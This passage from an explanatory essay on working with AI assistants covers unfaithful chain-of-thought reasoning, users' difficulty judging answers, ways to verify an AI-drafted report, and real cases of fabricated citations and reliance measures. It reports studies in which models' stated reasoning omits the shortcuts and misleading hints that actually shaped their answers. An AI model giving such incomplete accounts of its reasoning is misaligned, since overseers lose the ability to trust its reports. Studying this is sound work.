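Some assistants let users read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This seems to have made process discernment easier, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that chains of thought are often unfaithful. A faithful chain of thought identifies the factors that actually led to the answer and correctly describes how they did so.

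When researchers traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found that it combined ordinary addition with a shortcut resembling a lookup table, which recognized roughly what a number near 36 and a number near 60 add up to. Asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, but left out the shortcut. In other cases, a model writes a wrong intermediate result and then uses the right one without noting the correction. For example, it might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later add 13, the correct length, to the other two sides, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

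*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how often models fail to mention what influenced their answers. Young gave 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint. One hint claimed that a professor favored a particular answer, and another presented an answer as leaked information. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the model's reasoning and its final answer separately for words related to the hint.

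| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The final answer did not mention the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. The reasoning did mention it in most of those, so the reasoning is worth reading where the assistant shows it. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

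These figures are approximate because a keyword search misses paraphrases and can count a word that the model used for another purpose, and a model may sometimes have picked the hinted answer on its own. The method of measurement also matters a good deal. In a companion paper, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model, and Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. An earlier test of two models, which Barez and colleagues cite, found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. No single number describes how faithful displayed reasoning is, but none of these results would justify treating it as a full account.

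A model's written steps affect its final answer more on some tasks than on others. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by a small model, Gemma-2-9B, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The planted error led to a wrong final answer only 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, mostly because the model carried on as if the error weren't there, but 40.9% of the time on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Displayed reasoning may therefore be more informative on hard problems, although Jia and Mu tested only small models, and a step can influence the answer without fully explaining it.

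This evidence limits what process discernment can achieve, but a reader can still judge whether the written argument supports the conclusion. The manager can see that the inference from cycle lanes to sales is faulty without access to the model's internals. But the manager can't learn from the same text why the assistant recommended expansion. The request may have mentioned that the company was hoping to expand, and that remark may have influenced the recommendation even though the assistant's reasoning lists only market size, prices and competitors.

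Experiments are a better way to find such causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated why the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code that generates random numbers. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change how the code runs, the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts, so the names had misled it. The cargo-bike manager could run a similar test by submitting the request several times with and without the remark about hoping to expand. If the recommendation changes, the remark is influencing it, whatever the displayed reasoning contains.

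### The dependence argument

The most serious objection to relying on discernment is that people often ask an AI about things they don't know, so they lack the knowledge to judge the answers they most need. Anthropic comes close to conceding this in its own lesson on the framework, where learners practice on a topic they already know well, then consider how someone without that expertise might struggle to judge the same explanations. Lack of expertise is also the barrier to checking that users name most often.

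The argument is strong for a novice. Someone with no background in tax law who asks whether a bike subsidy counts as taxable income can judge whether the answer is clear and addresses the question. A language model's answers almost always have both qualities, so they are little evidence that the answer is right. A person who judges answers well in another subject may be unable to do so in tax law, and a certificate in AI fluency doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

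The argument's first premise doesn't always hold, however, because people also use AI to save time on work they could do themselves. A manager who has written ten market reports and asks for an eleventh has the knowledge to judge it, so the obstacles are time and attention. Most analytical work lies in between. The cargo-bike manager knows the business well but knows little about the neighboring country's subsidy rules, where the most expensive error is.

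The second premise, that judging an answer takes the knowledge needed to produce it, is false for many tasks. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes many trial divisions by hand, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A good answer is easier to recognize than to produce when it comes with a test the user can carry out.

| Task given to the AI | How the user could test the answer | Easier than doing the task? |
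|---|---|---|
| Find the factors of 8,633 | Multiply the factors | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Write a spreadsheet formula | Try it on rows with known results | Yes, for the cases tried |
| Find a survey that supports a claim | Open the survey and read the relevant page | Usually, if the user can understand it |
| List every rule that affects a subsidy | Search the rules again for anything missing | Barely |
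| Forecast sales in five years | Compare the forecast with actual sales | Yes, but too late to help |

Some open research problems belong near the top of this table. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 problems from mathematics and theoretical physics that were unsolved when chosen. They were selected so that people could check the decisive mathematical or computational claims in a proposed solution comparatively clearly. Checking may still take a specialist, and the need to select for this property suggests that many open problems lack it.

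TheoPhysEval supports the reply less well. Chandra and colleagues asked for problems whose solutions were simple to verify and hard to guess, and verification was simple because a specialist had already worked out the answer. A user with a real question has no such answer to check against. Chandra and colleagues also doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so an individual reader who received all of Astra's solutions would be a novice on most of them.

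Analytical work mixes tasks from the whole table. The growth rate and the survey are easy to test once someone thinks of testing them. The cycle-lane inference has no quick test, but general training in reasoning helps, because anyone who has learned to ask what else might explain a correlation can find the flaw without knowing the country. The dependence argument applies fully to the subsidy's end date, because a missing fact leaves nothing on the page to test. The manager needs to know already that such subsidies tend to expire, or to ask someone who does.

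### How well people judge their own results

People who can't judge an AI's answer can still act sensibly if they recognize that they can't and get help. To do this, they need a realistic idea of how well they are doing with the AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people have one. *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the paper as *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*.

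In the first of two studies, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT open beside them, and had to send it at least one message per question. They rated their confidence after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had gotten right. On average, they answered 13.0 correctly and estimated 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who answered the same questions without AI averaged 9.5, so ChatGPT seems to have helped a good deal. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so the participants as a group did slightly worse than if they had copied its answers, although 55% of them beat its average.

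Their confidence gave little indication of which answers were wrong. It averaged 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. Fernandes and colleagues also calculated how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and the average score was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many participants had left themselves little basis for judging the answers, since 145 of the 246 described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the question and accepting its answer.

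The second study offered a small bonus for accurate estimates and added a group without AI. The 245 people with ChatGPT scored 13.3 and estimated 17.1, while the 207 without it scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated by nearly four points and were about equally poor at judging which of their answers were right. The university's announcement is headlined *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (Aalto University), but this comparison doesn't support the claim that AI causes the overestimation. AI did change who was overconfident. Without it, weaker performers were also worse judges of their own work, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the researchers' statistical model, this pattern disappeared among people using ChatGPT, whose scores clustered near ChatGPT's own score.

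Whether people overestimate or underestimate their own performance also depends on the task. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants on average underestimated their scores on a six-point final test. They did so by 0.9 points in the group without AI and by 0.5 points in the group that used AI without added feedback or rewards. The differences between the experiment's five groups were not statistically significant.

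The result on AI literacy is the most relevant to the frameworks. Fernandes and colleagues had participants rate their own technical understanding of AI, critical appraisal of it and practical use of it on a 31-item questionnaire, and higher ratings did not go with more accurate self-assessment on any of the three scales. People who rated their technical understanding higher did not score higher on the test, but they overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. For critical appraisal, the scale closest to discernment, the correlation with overestimation was 0.10 in the first study, too small to distinguish from chance, and 0.14 in the second.

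These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in how far people overestimated. Fernandes and colleagues partly acknowledge a simple alternative explanation, that people who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test scores. In that case, the questionnaire was partly measuring overconfidence. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, offered another explanation in Aalto University's announcement, that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with these systems. Someone can know how a model predicts the next word and still be unable to judge whether its answer is right. The studies can't show what a course in discernment would do, because the researchers measured the literacy people already reported and didn't provide any training.

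## Diligence: checking the work and answering for it

People who can't tell whether an answer is right by reading it can often find out by checking it. Dakan and Feller count checking as part of diligence, which they define as "taking responsibility for what we do with AI and how we do it". They divide diligence into three kinds. Creation diligence means being thoughtful about which AI systems to use and how to work with them. Transparency diligence means being honest about AI's role with everyone who needs to know. Deployment diligence means taking responsibility for verifying and vouching for any output that a person uses or shares.

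In the cargo-bike case, the manager first exercises creation diligence by picking an assistant that can search the web and keeping dealers' confidential prices out of the request. Transparency diligence means telling the board that an assistant drafted the report. Deployment diligence means looking for the retailers' survey, correcting what is wrong and taking responsibility for the version that goes to the board. Someone still has to check the report, even if a well-chosen assistant makes fewer mistakes and a board that knows about the assistant reads more carefully.

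Verification takes more than rereading, because rereading compares the report only with itself and with what the reader already knows. It may expose a wrong growth rate but not an invented survey. Asking the assistant whether the survey is real doesn't help much either, because the same model invented it.

Responsibility also differs from blame. Being responsible for the report means having to check it, answer questions about it and correct mistakes. When something has gone wrong, blame is the judgment that a person fell short. Suppose the manager phones the ministry and an official gives the wrong end date for the subsidy. The manager still has to tell the board and correct the forecast, but few people would blame the manager. An organization that blames its staff for every error gives them a reason to hide the errors they find.

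### What a diligence statement is worth

In Anthropic's lesson on diligence, learners write a diligence statement, in which they acknowledge AI's role in a piece of work and accept responsibility for the result. In the sample, the writer names the assistant and the tasks it helped with, then affirms that all AI-generated content "underwent thorough review and evaluation". Learners answer questions about how they verified the work and draft the statement with Claude. Claude can therefore write the sentence about a thorough review even though it cannot check whether the review took place.

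Suppose the manager attaches the sample statement to the cargo-bike report and sends it to the board without reading it. The manager has disclosed the assistant's role and accepted responsibility, at least in the sense of being willing to take the blame. But the sentence about the review is false, so the manager has failed at both deployment and transparency. The board may also be worse off than with no statement, since directors who believe someone has checked the figures have less reason to check them.

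In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc.* (Will, 2025), a judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery found incorrect citations in a motion from a man who was representing himself. According to the law firm Morris James (2025), he admitted drafting the motion with AI tools but insisted that he had confirmed all the citations, even though some of the cases were fabricated.

Suppose another manager verifies all 40 claims, corrects the four errors and never mentions the assistant. The report is as reliable as it would have been with a disclosure. Whether this manager has failed at transparency depends on who needs to know about the assistant, and Dakan and Feller leave that to the context. A reasonable test is whether readers would treat the work differently if they knew. The board probably would, because even a careful manager can miss something, and a director who knows that language models invent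 sources would check the sources first. Disclosure also helps people trace the cause of an error that surfaces later. Still, unlike the first manager, this one has protected the company from a bad investment.

A diligence statement is more useful when it specifies the checks. Anthropic's *AI Diligence Statement* for its main course credits the human authors with "thorough validation, editing, and curation", but doesn't list which claims they compared with which sources. A sentence such as "I compared 12 of the 40 claims with original sources and did not check the other 28" would be more useful to a board.

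### Verifying the market report

The manager has one afternoon, about four hours, to check 40 claims. At 15 minutes each, checking them all would take ten hours, so some will have to go unchecked.

The first step is to list the claims, splitting any sentence that contains more than one. The sentence about the subsidy claims that the subsidy exists, that it is worth €1,000 per bike and that it will support demand for five years. When the third claim is listed separately, the analyst can see that it depends on when the subsidy ends.

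The second step is to rank the claims by how much harm they could do:

expected loss = chance that the claim is wrong × cost of acting on it if it is wrong

The manager has to guess both numbers, but rough guesses are enough to set an order. The figures below are illustrative, and two of the claims are true.

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected loss | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
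| The subsidy will last five years | 10% | €500,000 | €50,000 | 30 minutes |
| New cycle lanes will raise sales | 30% | €60,000 | €18,000 | 40 minutes |
| 62% of small shops plan to buy a cargo bike | 40% | €30,000 | €12,000 | 15 minutes |
| The company's bikes meet local safety rules | 2% | €500,000 | €10,000 | 30 minutes |
| Sales grew by 25% | 10% | €40,000 | €4,000 | 1 minute |
| The country has 5.8 million inhabitants | 1% | €5,000 | €50 | 2 minutes |

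The survey claim is the most suspicious in the table, but the subsidy claim ranks first because an error there could do much more damage. The growth rate ranks low, but the manager may as well start with it because it takes only a minute to check. Checking the first five claims takes just under two hours.

Next, the manager traces each of these claims to an independent source. For the subsidy, the manager checks the ministry's page or the text of the law and finds that payments stop next March. For the survey, the manager checks the association's list of publications. The survey could exist without being listed there, so the manager also writes to the association. A trade magazine that repeats the 62% figure would confirm it only if the magazine had obtained the figure independently. The assistant can speed up this step by quoting the exact passage behind each claim, with a link, but the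 manager still has to open the page because a model can misquote even a real source.

The manager then redoes the calculations and follows each correction through the rest of the report. Growth was 15%, not 25%. If the assistant used the wrong rate to project sales three years ahead, its forecast was about 90,000 bikes a year (46,000 × 1.25³), and the corrected forecast is about 70,000 (46,000 × 1.15³). If the manager corrected only the growth rate, the report would look right but still contain the wrong forecast. To check the cycle-lane argument, the manager can use the report's own table to compare towns of similar size and income and see whether those with more lanes still buy more bikes.

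One way to find what is missing from the report is to close it and list everything that has to be true for the company to make money in the new country, such as a price customers will pay, a place to repair the bikes and permission to sell them. Anything on the list but not in the report is a gap. Another way is to ask a local dealer what could make the plan fail. Either method might reveal the end of the subsidy even if the manager had not split the sentence, though asking the dealer is more likely to.

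Finally, the manager records what nobody checked. Suppose nine claims have been checked and 31 remain. If the manager spends the last of the afternoon checking ten of these at random and finds nothing wrong, that is less reassuring than it seems. If three of the 31 were wrong, a random ten would miss all three about 30% of the time.

This procedure finds all four errors in the example partly because the manager guessed well. A manager who thought the claim about a government subsidy was safe might have put the chance of an error at 1%, which would reduce the expected loss to €5,000 and move the claim from first place to fourth. Ranking claims therefore requires some of the subject knowledge that the dependence argument is about, such as knowing that subsidies often expire.

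### How experienced users check

In September 2026, Anthropic published *How people check Claude's work*, a study based on interviews with 129 people who had registered for one of its AI fluency courses. An interviewing program built on Claude asked them about their recent work with Claude and how they had judged it, and 94 completed the whole interview.

Just over half of participants (51%) described verifying Claude's output against something external, such as source documents, their own data, software tests or another person. About a tenth of those who checked combined several independent checks. Only a minority relied on reading through the answer for obvious errors, which Anthropic had expected most people to describe. The external category is broader than verification in the strict sense because it includes ten people who described asking a second AI.

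Sixty-two people named an obstacle to judging Claude's work, most often a lack of subject expertise. Anthropic had expected time pressure to be the most common. Some participants without a technical background described Claude leading them through software projects in which they couldn't tell good code from bad. One participant watched gardening videos to learn enough to evaluate Claude's advice. On a five-point scale, participants rated themselves higher on knowing when to verify an answer (3.9) than on judging whether it was correct (3.7) or complete (3.5).

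The interviews contained 18 substantial accounts of a missed error, and half of the people who gave them said they had changed how they work. Some now ask Claude to quote its source before offering an analysis, some approve each step of a long task instead of reviewing only the end, and some have several AI agents check different parts of the work. These procedures depend less on alertness than a resolution to read more carefully would. It is unknown whether they reduced missed errors, because Anthropic spoke to each person only once.

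The participants had signed up for a course on working with AI and volunteered for an unpaid interview, so they were not typical users. About two-thirds of those who answered the survey questions used AI daily, and a similar share had at least six months' experience. Anthropic makes no claim about how common these habits are among other people. All the evidence is self-reported, which probably overstates how often people check, because people asked how they check tend to remember the times they did. The 18 missed errors include only those that someone later discovered and remembered. Anthropic also has an interest in the results, a language model did the first sorting of the answers, and Dakan and Feller helped write the study. The study is most useful as a catalog of methods and obstacles.

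### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for job seekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the review cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

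The AI had a modest role in producing these errors. In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained that its team had used two AI tools after finishing the analysis. The team gave them a complete list of sources and asked them to complete and format the draft citations, and to shorten an existing summary of a court case. A model that completes citations is writing text and can cite books and articles that don't exist, so its work needs checking even though formatting may reasonably seem clerical.

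Deloitte's team should have caught the errors. According to the letter, everyone on it had training in the technology's limits and the importance of reviewing all outputs against source materials. The team reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Searching a library catalog might have exposed several of them in minutes. One newspaper query concerned two books with similar titles, both attributed to the same scholar, publisher and year.

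Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references and alerted the media. When a journalist sent questions to the department, Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day. Deloitte then confirmed the errors, and a fuller review found more. CFO Dive reported that the firm refunded more than A$97,000, or roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

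Deloitte's accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. In September, the firm described a review that had missed some errors. In October, its Australian chief executive wrote in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". Both accounts can be true if the review did not follow the firm's rules. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because the remedy could be to start comparing citations with their sources or, if the team already did that, to find a better method.

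The case also shows why a disclosure should name specific uses of AI. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze computer code. The errors came from other uses, and the letter records no agreement to those.

### The football match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, barred fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. For a further meeting on October 24, the force gave the group a written report on the risks. The report listed a match against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, as Maccabi's most recent in the UK, but that match never took place.

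Andy Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate, investigated. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), he told the home secretary that an interviewee from the force said the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The match was one of eight inaccuracies Cooke listed from the report. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), confidential evidence indicated that Copilot was also the source of some of the force's main claims about disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024.

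The group had decided on the ban on October 16, before it received the written report, so the invented match did not cause the ban. But the group's chair had asked for the report so that members could consider the matter afresh, and wanted information "capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The staff member who ran the search could have looked up the match in a list of results, and the officer who compiled the report could have asked where the claim came from. The force also had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but part of the report never went through it.

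The force already had the documents it needed to catch some of the other inaccuracies. The report said Maccabi fans had thrown innocent people into the river in Amsterdam. The Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group, and the official Dutch reports confirmed this. West Midlands Police had reviewed those reports while planning for the match. To verify a claim, someone has to compare it with the source, not just have the source on file. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessments. People with this bias favor evidence for what they already believe, so they are less likely to question a false claim that fits their view.

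Journalists, members of parliament and inspectors exposed the problems. On December 1 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee that the nonexistent match came from "social media scraping". On January 6 he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this by letter six days later. Staff had used Copilot without authorization and had not initially told him. The committee therefore found that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". If staff had disclosed their use of Copilot, he would have known where to look for the source of the match after the first hearing.

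The committee concluded that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence" and the advisory group had not challenged the evidence enough. On January 14, the home secretary said she had no confidence in the chief constable (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief*, 2026). He retired two days later (Biddle and Pollard, *Local UK police chief retires amid Maccabi fan ban row*, 2026).

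Individual blame is still undecided. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and the staff member. It alleges that the staff member took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and that Guildford may have failed to ensure due diligence over the report. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

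### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have firmer duties to check than most people who write reports. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law. This rule applies to each document and the person who signs it, whereas the European Union's duty to support AI literacy concerns a company's general efforts. The American Bar Association's more flexible guidance on generative AI lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the job, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

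The leading judgment is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which concerned the brief with six invented cases. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find them and alerted the court. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements once the court began asking questions.

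Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer at HEC Paris, has collected such cases in a public database since April 2025. It held 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, although more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. An entry can record a warning instead of a penalty, so the total does not show how many lawyers were punished. The database covers only false material that a court noticed and discussed.

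The errors have also become harder to see. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law, as Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. A search tool can establish whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case carefully to find out whether it supports the argument. Hicks adds two kinds of mistake, relying on overturned decisions and making arguments that hurt the client. An overturned decision is like the expiring subsidy, because anyone who looks it up will find that it is real.

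*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026) is a recent example. According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, yet he filed it without verifying the citations himself. He had used an AI search tool to revise the arguments and left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The cases were real, but the brief contained quotations that did not appear in them. After the other side pointed this out, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place.

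The judge ordered him to pay $2,500, as he was still responsible for the check even though he had delegated it. She did not penalize the firm, which had a policy requiring experienced lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. She also did not order him to take a course, because he had already completed several and taught the subject at the firm. The outcome distinguishes two responsibilities that "diligence" can refer to, taking reasonable precautions, as the firm had done, and answering for a document one has vouched for, as he had to.

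In this case, as in Deloitte's, someone outside the organization found the errors. When a colleague catches an invented case before filing, no court writes a decision about it. Public incidents are therefore nearly all failures of internal checking, so they aren't evidence that internal checks rarely work.

### Whether sanctions have reduced false citations

The *Mata* penalty made news around the world and clearly warned lawyers, but early sanctions did not stop the increase in filings with false citations. Vaquill counted four US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October 12. AI use also grew quickly in these years, so the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations may have fallen even as the number of such filings rose.

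Even a personal warning did not stop some lawyers from citing fake cases. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who was told that one of his filings cited a made-up precedent and promised that it would not happen again. One of the justices pointed out that his next sentence ended with citations to more cases that did not exist.

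The trend in 2026 looks more hopeful. Robert reports that Charlotin's count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would total about 200. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which would reduce false citations even among lawyers who check nothing.

The decline may also be smaller than it looks, because decisions can take time to reach the database. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712. Adding the 1,390 cases in Robert's four figures for 2026 gives 2,102, 232 fewer than the November total. If those figures count cases by decision date, roughly 230 older decisions entered the database late. A similar delay this year could erase most or all of the decline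 between the first and third quarters.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a tracker of confirmed and suspected UK cases, and its count was still rising in the autumn. It listed 76 cases on September 3 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by October 28 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Penalties probably have only a modest effect. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. How much a $3,000 penalty deters depends on the chance of being caught, which nobody knows. A lawyer who believes the citations are correct also has no reason to fear a penalty for false ones. Sanctions may do more to encourage candor after a mistake. In one order Vaquill quotes, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that a more forthcoming response would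 probably have earned a lighter sanction.

A better test would use randomly chosen filings, so that it didn't depend on which errors judges happen to notice. Some courts explicitly require filers to check their citations, including one whose rules say that filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Others, including the Fifth Circuit, have declined to require a certificate about AI use. Researchers could sample filings from both kinds of court, from before and after the rules changed, and run the citations through a lookup service such as the Free Law Project's, which can search more than 18 million citations. This would measure invented cases that nobody had caught, but someone would still have to read the real cases to check whether the lawyers had described them correctly.

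## Over-reliance and the argument that competent users prevent it

Over-reliance on AI means following it when it is wrong. This is one of four possible outcomes, depending on whether the AI is right and whether the person follows it. For example, a lawyer over-relies on AI by filing a brief that cites a case it invented, and a manager does so by repeating a false survey figure from it to the board.

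| | The person follows the AI | The person does not follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

These terms describe what a person did, not how careful the person was. A manager who spends an hour checking the subsidy claim and still misses the end date has over-relied on the AI. Another who accepts 36 correct claims without reading them has relied on all 36 appropriately. A researcher therefore has to see how a person handles incorrect output to learn anything about that person's judgment.

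Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often adopt one part of a language model's answer and reject another, so it makes little sense to ask whether they accepted "the advice". Reliance on a long answer is better measured in smaller units, such as the individual claims in the cargo-bike report. A manager who corrects the growth rate and keeps the other 39 claims has relied appropriately on 36 of them and over-relied on three. Counting is harder in a long conversation, where the assistant's first suggestion may influence everything the user asks afterward.

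### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Surveys often ask people how much they trust an AI system, but trust is an attitude, distinct from the act of relying on the system. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who doesn't trust a bank advisor but still decides that following the advice is the best option. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) adds that time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

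In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much participants said they relied on an AI system was only loosely related to how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people over-rely on the system, because a survey about the system in general can't separate following its good advice from following its bad advice.

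Agreement rates also don't account for whether the AI's advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice, a measure with the same limitation.

Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how widely accuracy can vary at a given agreement rate. Suppose an AI makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven and overrides three. All ten decisions are right if the person overrides the three wrong recommendations, but only four are right if the person overrides three right ones. The agreement rate is 70% in both cases. A person who overrides three at random will get 58% right on average, which is worse than the 70% they would get by following the AI every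 time.

Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported, can rise without any improvement in judgment. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, someone who can't tell this AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones and follows half of them will get 50% of decisions right. Following 90% of them, still without telling right from wrong, raises that to 66%. Judged by final accuracy, a course that only made people follow the AI more often would therefore appear to work. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this problem by separating the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell cases apart, much as signal detection theory separates a reader's threshold from their sensitivity.

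### Two measures of reliance

To find out whether advice changed a person's mind, the researcher needs to know what the person thought beforehand. Schemmer and colleagues have participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and answer again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They leave out the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The other four combinations give two rates:

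relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was wrong on half of the reviews the researchers had picked. Participants who saw only the advice adopted it in 29.6% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right (relative AI reliance), and kept 71.9% of their right answers when it was wrong (relative self-reliance). A person with perfect judgment would score 100% on both, so under-reliance was the bigger problem here. A second group also saw the words behind the model's verdict highlighted. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9%, a difference at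 the edge of statistical significance. Their relative self-reliance was 69.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the first group's.

Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported relative AI reliance, and nine reported relative self-reliance. Chanda, Wies and colleagues have since applied both measures to physicians answering dermatology questions (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026).

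An invented example shows what the two measures add. Two analysts each make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Each analyst is right 60 times alone, and the AI is right 80 times.

| First answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Analyst A finally right | Analyst B finally right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 | 18 |
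| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 77 | 77 |

Both analysts improve from 60% to 77%, but A has a relative AI reliance of 80% and a relative self-reliance of 30%, while B's figures are 60% and 90%. A gave up seven of the ten right answers that the AI contradicted. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which adapts the measures to advice from language models, also divides the rate at which people adopt correct advice by the rate at which they adopt wrong advice. This ratio is 6 for B (60% ÷ 10%) and about 1.1 for A (80% ÷ 70%), so A follows the AI almost as readily when it is wrong as when it is right.

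A does well only because the AI is usually right when they disagree. If the AI and the analyst had each been right in half of the 40 disagreements, A would have ended up right in 22 of them and B in 30. Both analysts finish below the 80% accuracy the AI achieves alone. A company that wanted only the highest average accuracy on these decisions would do better to accept the AI's answer every time, though that would mean accepting all 20 wrong ones.

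The measures suit experiments better than workplaces. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings people make no independent decision before the AI gets involved, and that people who do give a first answer may anchor on it. The measures also leave out cases where the person and the AI were both wrong. The cargo-bike manager never had a view on when the subsidy ends, so relative self-reliance cannot be measured there, although a manager who accepts the claim has clearly over-relied. For analytical work, it is more useful to define over-reliance broadly as accepting any wrong output. By that definition, A accepted wrong advice in 17 of 20 cases and B in 11.

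### The safeguard argument

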